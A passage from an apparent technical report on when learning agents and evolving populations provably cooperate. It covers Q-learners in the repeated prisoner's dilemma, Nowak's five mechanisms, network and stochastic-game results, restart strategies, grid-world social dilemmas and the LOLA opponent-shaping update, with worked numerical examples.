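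Barfuss and Meylahn's proposed explanation is that noise dislodges learners from always-defect and grim trigger more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. This is a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from simulations. Their payoffs also favour cooperation. One of their two games has T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. Halving the running example's payoffs gives the same game except that S is −0.5, so a lone cooperator loses considerably more there.

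Geng and colleagues derive how the size of the noise depends on the size of the batch B. The random part of an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large has half the noise. For two copies of a learner playing a single-round stag hunt with rare exploration, they also estimate how long the copies stay in each equilibrium. Leaving out less important factors, the expected waiting times are

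$$\text{leaving defection: } \exp\!\left[\frac{B}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{P-S}{R-S}\Big)^{2}\right] \qquad \text{leaving cooperation: } \exp\!\left[\frac{B}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{R-T}{T-P}\Big)^{2}\right]$$

Each fraction compares the advantage of the current move with the variation in the other move's payoff. In the stag hunt from the first table in this report (T = 3, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), with α = 0.1, the exponent is 0.625B for leaving defection and 2.5B for leaving cooperation. Adding ten rounds to the batch multiplies the time learners take to leave defection by about 500 and the time they take to leave cooperation by about 70 billion. Larger batches therefore keep learners in defection for longer, but over a long enough run they also increase the share of time spent cooperating.

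Geng and colleagues conclude that learners spend more time cooperating if cooperation is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either move. This condition is not necessary, because in the example cooperation lasts longer even though both moves do equally well against such a partner.

This comes close to a selection guarantee, but it relies on approximating the updates by a continuous random process. It also covers only a stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the nearest result is in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026), which studies two Q-learners with separate tables. Their step size and exploration rate never decline, as might be true of software that has to keep adapting.

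With one round of memory, each such learner has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the step size is small enough, the learners never settle on one pair and keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. The learners therefore cannot converge permanently to cooperation, so the relevant measure is the share of time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that this share settles at a value that does not depend on the starting point. Proving this would be a step toward a selection guarantee.

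In the meantime, they offer a rule of thumb for when the learners spend more time cooperating than defecting. It compares how far ahead the prescribed moves are at each equilibrium, because chance reverses a small lead more easily than a large one. In simulations, the rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

By this reasoning, the running example is a hard case for cooperation. At γ = 0.9, the smallest margin is 0.8 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1 for always-defect, so always-defect should be slightly harder to leave. This comparison ignores how often the players update each estimate. In Barfuss and Meylahn's game, the margins are about 0.5 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.2 for always-defect, which fits the high rate of cooperation they found. Raising b from 3 to 5 in the running example would increase the margin for win-stay,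 lose-shift to 2.6 and leave the margin for always-defect at 1. Geng and colleagues used b = 5 and a higher γ of 0.999 in their simulations, and their agents moved from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

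## When does a whole population provably move to cooperation?

The learning results so far mostly concern pairs. In a large population, whether cooperators do better than defectors also depends on whom they meet. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and only once, cooperators receive help no more often than defectors do. Helping others also leaves them worse off, so they die out. Cooperation can spread only if something directs its benefits towards other cooperators.

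### Five rules

Nowak lists five mechanisms that can do this, and for each of them b/c must exceed a number that the mechanism sets. The easiest rule to derive is the one for relatives. Suppose a fraction r of each individual's encounters are with relatives who use the same strategy. The rest are with random members of the population, of whom a share x cooperate. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{cooperator: } r(b-c) + (1-r)(bx - c) \qquad\qquad \text{defector: } (1-r)\,bx$$

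The difference is rb − c, so cooperators earn more whenever b/c > 1/r. Since x has cancelled out, this holds however rare cooperators are. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition is met for helping siblings (r = 1/2) but not cousins (r = 1/8).

| Mechanism | b/c must exceed | Condition at b/c = 3 | Is universal defection still stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/r, where r is relatedness | r > 1/3 | no |
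| Direct reciprocity | 1/δ, where δ is the chance of another round | δ > 1/3 | yes |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/q, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | q > 1/3 | yes |
| Network reciprocity | k, the number of neighbours | k < 3 | no |
| Group selection | 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n/m < 2 | no |

The five rules look similar but give guarantees of different strengths. Where universal defection is unstable, cooperators have the advantage at every mix of the two strategies, so a very large population is guaranteed to converge to cooperation from any mixed start. The two reciprocity rules guarantee only that cooperation is stable once established. They don't specify how much of the population must already reciprocate for cooperation to take over.

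Nowak therefore gives stricter conditions for reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has a larger basin of attraction than defection if b/c > (2 − δ)/δ, which means δ > 1/2 in the running example. For a single tit-for-tat player to have a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N whose other members all defect, b/c must exceed (3 − 2δ)/δ, which means δ > 3/5. (1/N is the chance for a neutral newcomer, whose strategy makes no difference to its success.) The same conditions apply to reputation, with q in place of δ. All of them assume that only two strategies compete, and a third can undo the result, as earlier sections showed.

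### Cooperation on networks

The network rule comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues. Each individual occupies a point on a network and either cooperates with all k neighbours or defects against all of them. At each step, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness.

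Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. The cooperator loses ck by cooperating. Because offspring settle next to their parents, cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, not counting the empty place, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Its payoff is therefore higher than the defector's by b − ck, which is positive if b/c > k.

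This calculation is an approximation for networks much larger than k in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. It also assumes *weak selection*, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness. In a population of 100, a neutral newcomer takes over with probability 1%. A favoured cooperator has only a slightly better chance, so it still dies out almost 99% of the time, while a lone defector among cooperators has a chance below 1%. The selection guarantee is therefore that, if rare mutations in both directions are equally common, the population spends more than half its time in full cooperation, though perhaps only slightly more.

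The result also depends on how strategies spread. If individuals compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own strategy, selection favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds k + 2. On a ring, where k = 2, the running example meets the condition under the original rule but not under this one. If instead a fit individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because only individuals on the boundary between cooperators and defectors matter, and there the defector benefits from the cooperator it is competing with.

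Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, replaced the approximation with an exact formula for any network, including networks whose links differ in strength. They keep the weak-selection assumption. Imagine tracing two individuals' ancestors back through the network as random walks. Let tₙ be the expected time until the walks meet if the two individuals are n random steps apart. This also equals the expected time during which the two have different strategies, before one strategy takes over at time T. Since a cooperator competes for places with individuals two steps away, it needs a higher average payoff than they have:

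$$-cT + b(T-t_1) \;>\; -c(T-t_2) + b(T-t_3)$$

The left side is the cooperator's cost and the help it gets from its neighbours. The right side is the same for an individual two steps away, whose own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. T cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}$$

provided that t₃ is larger than t₁. A computer can find these times for any given network by solving a system of linear equations.

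On a star, where every link runs through a central hub, t₁ and t₃ are equal, so no benefit is large enough. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold to 5/2, which the running example meets. Joining them through two outer points gives a threshold of exactly 3, which the example just misses. Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. In 71% of them some value of b/c was high enough, and the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours, so the simple rule underestimates the b/c needed on such networks.

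Strong ties between pairs help most. Suppose each individual in a large network has ten ordinary neighbours and one partner with whom it interacts w times as often as with each of the others. The threshold is (w + 10)²/(w² + 10), which falls from 11 when w = 1 to just below 3 when w = 13, even though everyone still has eleven neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) expresses the effect of structure as an "effective degree", roughly the number of neighbours that matter, for networks in which everyone's links have the same total strength.

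The formula assumes weak selection, but it was still accurate in simulations where cooperating lowered fitness by 2.5%. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Software agents that copy their neighbours purely according to payoff would be under strong selection, so a designer could not rely on the formula for them.

### Learners who differ in speed

Wolfe and Plotkin study a population in which every agent adjusts its own strategy to raise its payoff, rather than inheriting or copying a strategy as in the models above. A strategy consists of two probabilities: *reciprocity* p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and *forgiveness* q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Always-defect is (0, 0), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1 − c/b). Agents play for so long that only average payoffs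 matter, and every probability stays between 0.001 and 0.999.

Each extra round in which an agent cooperates lowers its payoff by c and, through its partner's response, raises it by b(p − q) on average, where p and q are the probabilities that the partner cooperates after the agent cooperates and after it defects. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff if the partner's p − q exceeds c/b, and cooperating less raises it if p − q is below c/b. An agent cooperates more when either its own p or its own q increases, so the slopes of its payoff in these two probabilities always have the same sign, and the partner's strategy alone determines that sign.

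An agent gains by cooperating more against tit-for-tat, where p − q is 1, and by cooperating less against unconditional cooperators and defectors, where p − q is 0. Every strategy earns the same against generous tit-for-tat, because p − q equals c/b.

In the main simulation, 2,500 agents started with random strategies and all played each other, with c/b = 1/2. After each step, every agent adjusted its strategy in the direction that raised its average payoff fastest, by an amount proportional to its *learning rate*. When every rate was 0.2, the population ended in always-defect. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the maximum.

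This happens because random strategies have an average p − q of 0, so at first everyone gains by lowering both probabilities. Fast learners soon reach always-defect. Once most agents defect, forgiveness (q) lowers an agent's payoff in almost every round, but reciprocity (p) hardly affects it because there is hardly any cooperation to reciprocate. Slow learners who began with a high p therefore lose their forgiveness and keep most of their reciprocity. When forgiveness has vanished everywhere, these agents gain enough from each other that the rest of the population moves towards reciprocity too. As reciprocity spreads, forgiveness becomes beneficial again and rises to about 1 − c/b.

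With equal learning rates, the agents reach this unforgiving stage with higher average reciprocity, but without the few highly reciprocal agents needed for recovery. To check that these agents made the difference, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates at that stage. Populations that had learned at varied rates until then still went on to cooperate after switching to equal, sufficiently low rates, and populations that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied rates.

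The proofs cover only parts of this story:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Once forgiveness has vanished, a population with too little reciprocity ends in always-defect, whatever its learning rates | proved |
| Once forgiveness has vanished, a population with enough reciprocity ends in tit-for-tat | proved only if agents cannot become forgiving again |
| If everyone reciprocates cooperation as fully as possible, the pressure on forgiveness vanishes only at generous tit-for-tat | proved |
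| If all agents share one strategy with p − q below c/b, and one sufficiently low learning rate, they never reach generous tit-for-tat | proved |
| Varied rates lead from random strategies to generous tit-for-tat | simulated |
| Populations with varied rates recover from small shocks | simulated |

A population has "enough reciprocity" when the average of (bs − c)(1 + s) across its agents is positive, where s is an agent's p − q. If everyone plays either tit-for-tat or always-defect, more than about 1/5 of them must play tit-for-tat in the running example, and more than 1/3 at c/b = 1/2. But the theorem's restriction is unrealistic, because agents in a sufficiently reciprocal population gain by forgiving. The simulated population with varied rates never met the condition while it was still unforgiving, so the theorem doesn't explain its success. The equal-rate population met the condition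 for always-defect by step 1,900. Wolfe and Plotkin have therefore proved more about how learners end up defecting than about how they come to cooperate.

Generous tit-for-tat is provably an equilibrium, but it isn't locally stable. Every strategy earns the same against it, so an agent displaced from it has no immediate incentive to return. In 500 simulated shocks to populations of 250 agents, populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, though indirectly, while populations with equal rates never did.

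Adding small random changes to each update also led populations with equal rates to something close to generous tit-for-tat. But in a separate simulation of isolated pairs, which used smaller random changes and a lower learning rate, about 99% of the pairs ended up almost never cooperating. At low values of b/c, no amount of variation in the rates helped.

### Partners who start over

Reciprocity depends on partners staying together, because a defector that can leave and start again with somebody new may escape punishment. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a population in which each agent follows a fixed sequence of m moves and then repeats the last one forever. Two partners continue until their moves differ, and then both restart their sequences.

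Agents who cooperate from the start are then easy to exploit. In the donation game, a defector earns 3 in the first round, causes a restart, and earns 3 again, without end. Suppose instead that the agreed sequence opens with one round of mutual defection. A player who defects in round 2 earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, an average of 1.5 per round, while one who follows the sequence soon earns 2 in every round. The opening defections, called the *hazing period*, lower the payoff at the start of each new relationship, which deters players from deviating in their current one.

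For very patient players, a hazing period of n rounds is long enough if

$$n(R-P) > T-R$$

In the running example, one round of hazing is enough if δ > 1/2. This is the same threshold as for win-stay, lose-shift, which also punishes for one round. Longer hazing works for less patient players too, lowering the threshold towards grim trigger's 1/3.

Russell and colleagues analyse this population with *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below average. They prove that, for patient players, a sequence other than always-defect is stable exactly when it opens with enough defections and ends in cooperation, whatever the moves in between. The running example, with seven moves, has 32 such sequences. If a small disturbance moves the population away from one of them, the population returns to it exponentially fast.

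They also prove that always-defect's basin of attraction shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer and players more patient. The proof compares always-defect with the sequence that defects until its last move and then cooperates. Every other sequence cooperates sooner, which triggers a restart, so these two earn the same against all the others. Their relative shares alone therefore determine which one gains on the other. In the running example with very patient players, this means always-defect's basin covers at most 1/(2m − 2) of all starting points, or about 8% for seven moves.

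A population that avoids always-defect could still end up in many places, and the theorem does not identify which. Russell and colleagues give a complete answer only for three-move sequences in games where T + P is at least 2R. The running example is too mild a dilemma to qualify. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9, they prove that the population converges either to always-defect or to two defections followed by cooperation, and they identify exactly which starting points lead to each. By their formula, about 59% lead to the cooperative sequence. If δ is below about 0.62, every mixed starting point leads to defection.

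Longer sequences require simulation. In runs from 100,000 starting points with seven-move sequences, those with long hazing periods had the largest basins of attraction, even though shorter hazing periods give higher payoffs. At δ = 0.9 in the running example, two partners who haze for one round earn a total of 18 each, compared with about 14.6 each if they haze for three rounds.

The less efficient sequences win because early cooperators can be exploited by everyone who waits longer, and longer sequences allow more ways to wait. Suppose very patient agents haze for either one round or two. Each kind averages about 2 per round with its own kind. When the two kinds meet, they disagree in every second round, and the agent that is still hazing exploits the one that has begun to cooperate. The exploiter averages 1.5 per round and the other agent −0.5. The shorter hazing period therefore spreads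 only if more than five-sixths of the population already uses it.

Accidental restarts weaken the result. If partners who agree are separated by accident with probability ε each round, a stable cooperative sequence can still exist as long as ε is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 2/3 in the running example. But the proof no longer shows that always-defect's basin vanishes, even for very long sequences and very patient players.

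### Competition between learning rules

Each of these models assumes a fixed rule for how strategies change. If agents or their designers can replace a learning rule that performs badly, the rule has to survive competition with other rules. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* tests whether the selfish rule and the fairness-based rule described earlier do so. The fairness-based rule raises the joint payoff when both players earn similar amounts and otherwise narrows the gap between their payoffs.

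The fairness-based rule can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Both players earn 0 there, so their payoffs are already equal and the rule's user tries to raise the joint payoff, which makes it cooperate occasionally. By cooperating conditionally, the user can reach a strategy against which cooperation is the partner's best reply, and the partner then learns to cooperate for its own benefit. Both parts of the rule are necessary, since in simulations learners who pursued only the joint payoff were exploited, while pursuing only equality often left players with equally low payoffs.

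Whether the fairness-based rule spreads depends on how long agents learn before they compare results. With b = 2 and c = 1, selfish learning wins if agents have fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. Between about 20 and 60, the more common rule tends to win. Beyond about 60, the fairness-based rule takes over from any starting mix. In one run, which used payoffs from after learning had finished, it spread from 0.1% of the population.

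These outcomes follow from the replicator equation once the average payoff of each rule against each other rule is known. But those payoffs come from simulations, so convergence is not fully proven. The result also covers only two competing rules, and a third might exploit the winner.

Selfish learning also survives in some games. In the hero game, the best outcome is for one player to cooperate while the other defects. In simulations of this game, two selfish learners always reached the highest possible average payoff, though they often shared it unequally. The fairness-based rule would split the same total more evenly, but selection acts on average payoffs, so the rule gains no advantage and cannot invade.

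## What changes when the environment itself changes?

Most of the theorems so far assume that players face the same payoffs in every round, whatever they did before. But in a fishery, overfishing this year leaves fewer fish for next year, so defecting also changes the game everyone plays afterwards. Game theorists call this a *stochastic game*. It has several states, each with its own payoffs, and the players' moves, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state. Every sequential social dilemma is a stochastic game.

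### Five test games

Researchers usually study learning in these dilemmas with small grid worlds. Leibo and colleagues introduced two of these, Gathering and Wolfpack. Mu and colleagues list both as commonly used, along with Coins and Cleanup.

| Game | What earns reward | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 1 per apple; apples reappear after a fixed delay | collecting apples peacefully | hitting the other agent twice with a beam, which removes it for a while |
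| Wolfpack | catching prey; every wolf near the catch is paid, and each gets more if both are there | hunting together | hunting alone |
| Coins | 1 per coin of either colour | leaving the other agent's colour | taking it, which costs the other agent 2 |
| Cleanup | 1 per apple; apples grow only if the water supply is clean enough | cleaning, which earns nothing | only collecting apples |
| Harvest | 1 per apple; apples regrow faster where more are left | leaving some apples | stripping the patch |

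Cooperating in Harvest requires only restraint, not the unrewarded work that Cleanup requires. The games' names sometimes differ between papers, and *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses Harvest's regrowth rule in a game it calls Gathering. Apples in that game regrow at a rate proportional to the number of apples nearby, so a patch with none left stays empty.

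### What the 2017 experiments found

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Gathering and Wolfpack. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. The researchers first varied the environment. In Gathering, agents fired more often when apples took longer to reappear and when a hit removed the other agent for longer. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger and when a wolf could share in it from further away.

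They then varied the learners themselves. A theory of cooperation should reproduce these results too.

| Change | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | rises | rises | delayed rewards explain Gathering; Wolfpack is unexplained |
| Larger store of past experience | falls | falls | informal only |
| Larger neural network | rises | falls | informal only |

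Patience favours whichever behaviour is rewarded later. This explains why the effect of the discount factor seems to contradict the theory of repeated games, in which patience supports cooperation. In the donation game, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later punishment, whereas in Gathering an agent first spends time aiming and gets its reward afterwards, when it has the apples to itself.

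A small calculation reproduces this. Suppose an agent gives up one apple in the time it takes to tag the other agent, then collects 0.1 extra apples per step for the next 25 steps. With γ = 0.99, those extra apples have a discounted value of about 2.2 apples, so tagging is worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, their value is about 0.8, so it isn't. If apples are so plentiful that being alone brings no extra apples, tagging is never worthwhile, which fits the finding that even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples were abundant. The calculation ignores retaliation, but these agents chose actions from the current image alone, so they could not remember who had fired first.

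In the second row, Leibo and colleagues use "batch" to mean the store of past experience from which an agent learns, and they compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The earlier finding that smaller batches help learners escape defection is about the number of samples used for each update, so it doesn't explain this result. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent makes it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

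They explain the effect of network size by arguing that harder behaviours need larger networks. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, which summarises the same work, adds that agents with greater capacity fired more at every level of scarcity.

This last finding is a serious problem for any theory based only on the four payoffs. Leibo and colleagues measured T, R, P and S by playing trained policies against each other, and found prisoner's dilemmas in both games. A theory that uses only these numbers must treat the two games alike, yet the same change to the agents had opposite effects.

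### Why proofs for matrix games do not carry over

Bertrand and colleagues' convergence proof works because optimism about a single move is enough to start cooperation. In Wolfpack, no single move is enough, because an agent has to learn a long sequence of steps that earns the bonus only if its partner has learned a matching sequence. An agent that is optimistic about the first step still has to learn the rest, and Leibo and colleagues point out that practising cooperation may be difficult with a partner that is determined to defect.

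Agents also see only part of the environment. Win-stay, lose-shift requires a player to know both players' last moves, but an agent in Gathering sees a window of 16 by 21 squares and may miss what its rival does elsewhere. Du and colleagues note that agents with partial observations need more experience to learn, and that noisy observations make learning less stable.

Neural networks cause a different problem because one update can change the estimates for many observations, whereas a Q-table update changes only one entry. The stability proof for table-based learners relies on small errors leaving the best moves unchanged. With a network, correcting the estimate for one observation may shift the estimates for another enough to change its best move.

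Equilibria are also harder to compute in stochastic games. Littman and Stone's efficient algorithm for two-player repeated games works because patient players can threaten each other with future punishment. A stochastic game may end after one round, so that players can't make such threats and its equilibria are those of the one-shot game. An algorithm that could solve every two-player stochastic game could therefore solve every two-player one-shot game, and there is no known algorithm that does this efficiently.

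According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), it is still an open problem whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a *uniform* equilibrium payoff. Players can nearly achieve such a payoff with strategies that work in every sufficiently long game and for every sufficiently high discount factor. Simple strategies may not be enough. In the Big Match, a two-player game that Gillette introduced in 1957, a player must take the full history into account to play near-optimally.

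### A folk theorem for stochastic games

For patient players with a fixed discount factor, more is known. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to changing environments. His version uses long-run feasible and minimax payoffs, because payoffs in a single round now depend on the state. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) gives his assumptions:

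- The feasible long-run payoffs do not depend on the starting state.
- Each player's long-run minimax payoff does not depend on the starting state either.
- The set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, so the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

The first assumption rules out permanent damage. An endless game of Harvest violates it, because agents who start with no apples can never earn anything. A single defection that destroys the last apples removes the future rewards and punishments that the folk theorem depends on.

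Fudenberg and Yamamoto proved a similar theorem for games in which all players but one can always steer the game to any state, even if it takes many rounds. Yamamoto (2015), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, proved another for players who observe only their payoffs and noisy public information about the state, not the state itself. These theorems all guarantee that equilibria exist, but they leave as many to choose from as the original folk theorem.

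### A donation game with two states

Geng and colleagues study a simple case with two states, a productive state A and a degraded state B. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c in either state, and raises the partner's payoff by b_A in state A but only b_B in state B. The next round is in state A if both players cooperate and in state B otherwise. Dutta's assumptions hold because two cooperators can always restore state A and a player's minimax payoff is 0 in both states. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's condition fails because one player cannot restore state A alone.

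Suppose the agents see the current state but not each other's past moves, and both always cooperate. A player who defects once saves c today. The next round is then in state B, where the partner's cooperation is worth b_B instead of b_A, and after that the environment recovers. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$\gamma\,(b_A-b_B) > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{b_A-b_B}$$

The same calculation applies in state B, where a defector delays the recovery by one round. If agents instead cooperate in state A and defect in state B, one defection ends cooperation for good, as it does under grim trigger, and the threshold is the same.

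| Both agents cooperate in | Stable under Q-learning if | Threshold at b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both states | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.67 |
| state A only | γ > c/b_A | 0.33 |
| neither state | always | – |

With these numbers and γ = 0.9, cooperating in state A is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Cooperating in state B is worth 0.5 now and 0.9 × 20 from the next round on, for a total of 18.5. Defecting in state A is worth 3 + 0.9 × 18.5 = 19.65, so cooperating is better by 0.35. The margin in state B is the same. If b_B were 2 instead of 1.5, a player who defected would gain 1 immediately and lose at most 1 in the next round, so no γ below 1 would be high enough to sustain cooperation.

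Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the ordinary donation game, but here changes in the environment punish defection. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and γ = 0.999, agents that initially always defected consistently learned to cooperate in both states. However, this cooperation is not robust. With b_B = 1.5, a persistent defector earns 1.5 per round in state B from a partner that keeps cooperating, and the partner loses 1 per round until it learns to stop.

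A changing environment can sustain cooperation even in a game with a known last round. Suppose each player also receives an income of 2 in every round spent in state A, whatever they do. Both still defect in round 100. But a player who defects in round 99 gains 1 and then loses the income of 2 in round 100, so both cooperate in round 99 and every earlier round. Without the income, mutual defection in the last round yields 0 in both states, so by backward induction both players defect in every round.

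### Reciprocity and the environment together

Players who can also respond to each other's moves punish a defector twice. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed win-stay, lose-shift in a game with the same transitions, with benefits b₁ in the better state and b₂ in the worse one. For very patient players, a single defection has the following effects:

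1. The defector saves c.
2. In the next round both players defect, so the defector loses b₁ − c.
3. Both then cooperate again, but still in the worse state, which costs the defector another b₁ − b₂.
4. The better state returns.

Defecting brings no net gain if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which gives 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In a game that never changes, the condition is b ≥ 2c. In Hilbe and colleagues' main example, b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, so a defector gains 1 and loses 1.8. The loss would only equal the gain if every round were played in the better state, and would be 0.2 if every round were played in the worse state.

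The inequality guarantees only that cooperation is an equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues used simulations in which players imitate those who earn more to study how often populations reach that equilibrium. In their example, populations soon cooperated almost fully, although neither game produced much cooperation when played alone.

They also simulated all eight rules under which the number of cooperators in one round determines the next state. Cooperation evolved only under the two rules in which mutual cooperation leads to the better state and mutual defection to the worse one. The state that followed a single defection made no difference because, as the steps above show, both players defect in the next round, and mutual defection has a payoff of 0 in either state.

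Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection damages the public good. In a game with four players and five states, players cooperated 90% of the time when any defection immediately reduced the good's value to its minimum, 77% when the decline was gradual and 68% when it was delayed. They cooperated only 15% of the time when the value stayed high whatever they did. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of feedback can also greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires on networks.

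### Does it help to know the state?

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that players usually, but not always, cooperate more when they know what condition their environment is in. Two of their examples, both with b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, differ in a single transition.

In the first, any defection in the better state leads to the worse one, and the better state returns after one round whatever the players do. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains 1 and then loses 0.8 in the round of mutual defection. The better state has returned by the time the players cooperate again, so the defector loses nothing more and comes out ahead. Players who can see the state can deter defection more effectively by continuing to defect until the worse state occurs a second time. The original defector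 then loses 0.8 twice and another 0.5 when cooperation resumes in the worse state, for a total of 2.1. In simulations, populations that could see the state consistently cooperated, while those that couldn't mostly defected.

In the second example, the worse state lasts until at least one player cooperates. A defector now loses 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 against ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, which is enough to deter defection even when players have no information about the state. Both informed and uninformed populations mostly cooperated, but the uninformed ones cooperated more. Informed players have many strategies that differ only slightly from win-stay, lose-shift. These can spread by chance and occasionally allow defectors to invade, much as unconditional cooperators do in a population of tit-for-tat players.

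Kleshnina and colleagues then examined all 64 games with two states and no randomness in the transitions. They proved that when payoffs have only a very small effect on whom players imitate, information increases cooperation in 16 of these games, reduces it in 16 and makes no difference in 32. When payoffs mattered more, information helped in a clear majority of the games where it made any difference, and ignorance had a sizeable advantage in only two. They found no simple rule that predicts which games these will be.

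### Larger groups and more states

In larger groups, each player has less influence on the environment. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game in which k players can each contribute c. The game multiplies the contributions by r_A in the better state or r_B in the worse one and divides the result equally. The better state collapses with a probability equal to the share of players who defect, and recovers only if everyone cooperates.

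Suppose everyone contributes in both states. A player who defects in the better state saves c but loses r_A·c/k, its own share of what its contribution would have produced. The defection also causes a collapse with probability 1/k, which costs the player c(r_A − r_B) in the next round. Cooperation is therefore stable if

$$k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A-r_B)$$

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, which ensures that players also want to restore the environment after a collapse. Geng and colleagues' simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999. The limit is then about 4.4, so groups of three or four can sustain cooperation but groups of five cannot.

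Much larger groups can cooperate if everyone defects after a collapse, because the punishment then lasts forever. Geng and colleagues' formula for this case gives a maximum group size of 1,800 with the same numbers. But if players defect by accident 0.5% of the time, the first collapse comes after about 200 rounds on average, and the group would recover only if every player cooperated by accident at once.

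Their stability theorem covers any finite number of states, agents and observations, so it also applies to environments that recover slowly. One can add a middle state to the two-state donation game, so that the benefits are 3, 2.25 and 1.5. Any defection leads to the worst state, and each round of mutual cooperation improves the environment by one step. Defecting in the best state now reduces the player's payoff by 1.5 in the next round and 0.75 in the one after, so cooperation there requires a γ of only about 0.53, compared with 0.67 before. In the worst state, however, a round of cooperation adds only 0.75 to the payoff in each of the next two rounds, and the threshold rises to about 0.76. With γ = 0.7, agents would therefore keep cooperating in the best state but would not cooperate to restore the environment from the worst. The same trade-off may explain why Hilbe and colleagues' simulated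 players earned most when recovery was neither certain nor very unlikely.

The theorem still requires each agent to keep a separate estimate for every observation and move, so it applies to simplified models of Harvest or Cleanup, but not to agents that learn these games from images with a neural network.

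## What has been proved about agents that shape each other's learning?

Most of the learners discussed so far respond to what their partner does now and ignore how the partner will change. Opponent shapers try to steer that change. This has led selfish agents to cooperate in many experiments, but researchers have proved much less than these experiments suggest.

### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually shortened to LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹ fastest, as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after its partner has taken one naive learning step. To a first approximation, its update is

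$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \alpha\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The term with α alone is the naive learner's entire update, where α is the agent's step size. The last term accounts for the agent's influence on its partner's learning. Its first factor, the gradient of V¹ with respect to θ², measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy. Its second factor measures how the agent's own policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. The partner's step size, η, sets how far the partner moves.

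In the single-round donation game, the partner's payoff falls by 1 for each unit of its own cooperation, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot change that rate, so the second factor is 0 and LOLA learns to defect, just as a naive learner does.

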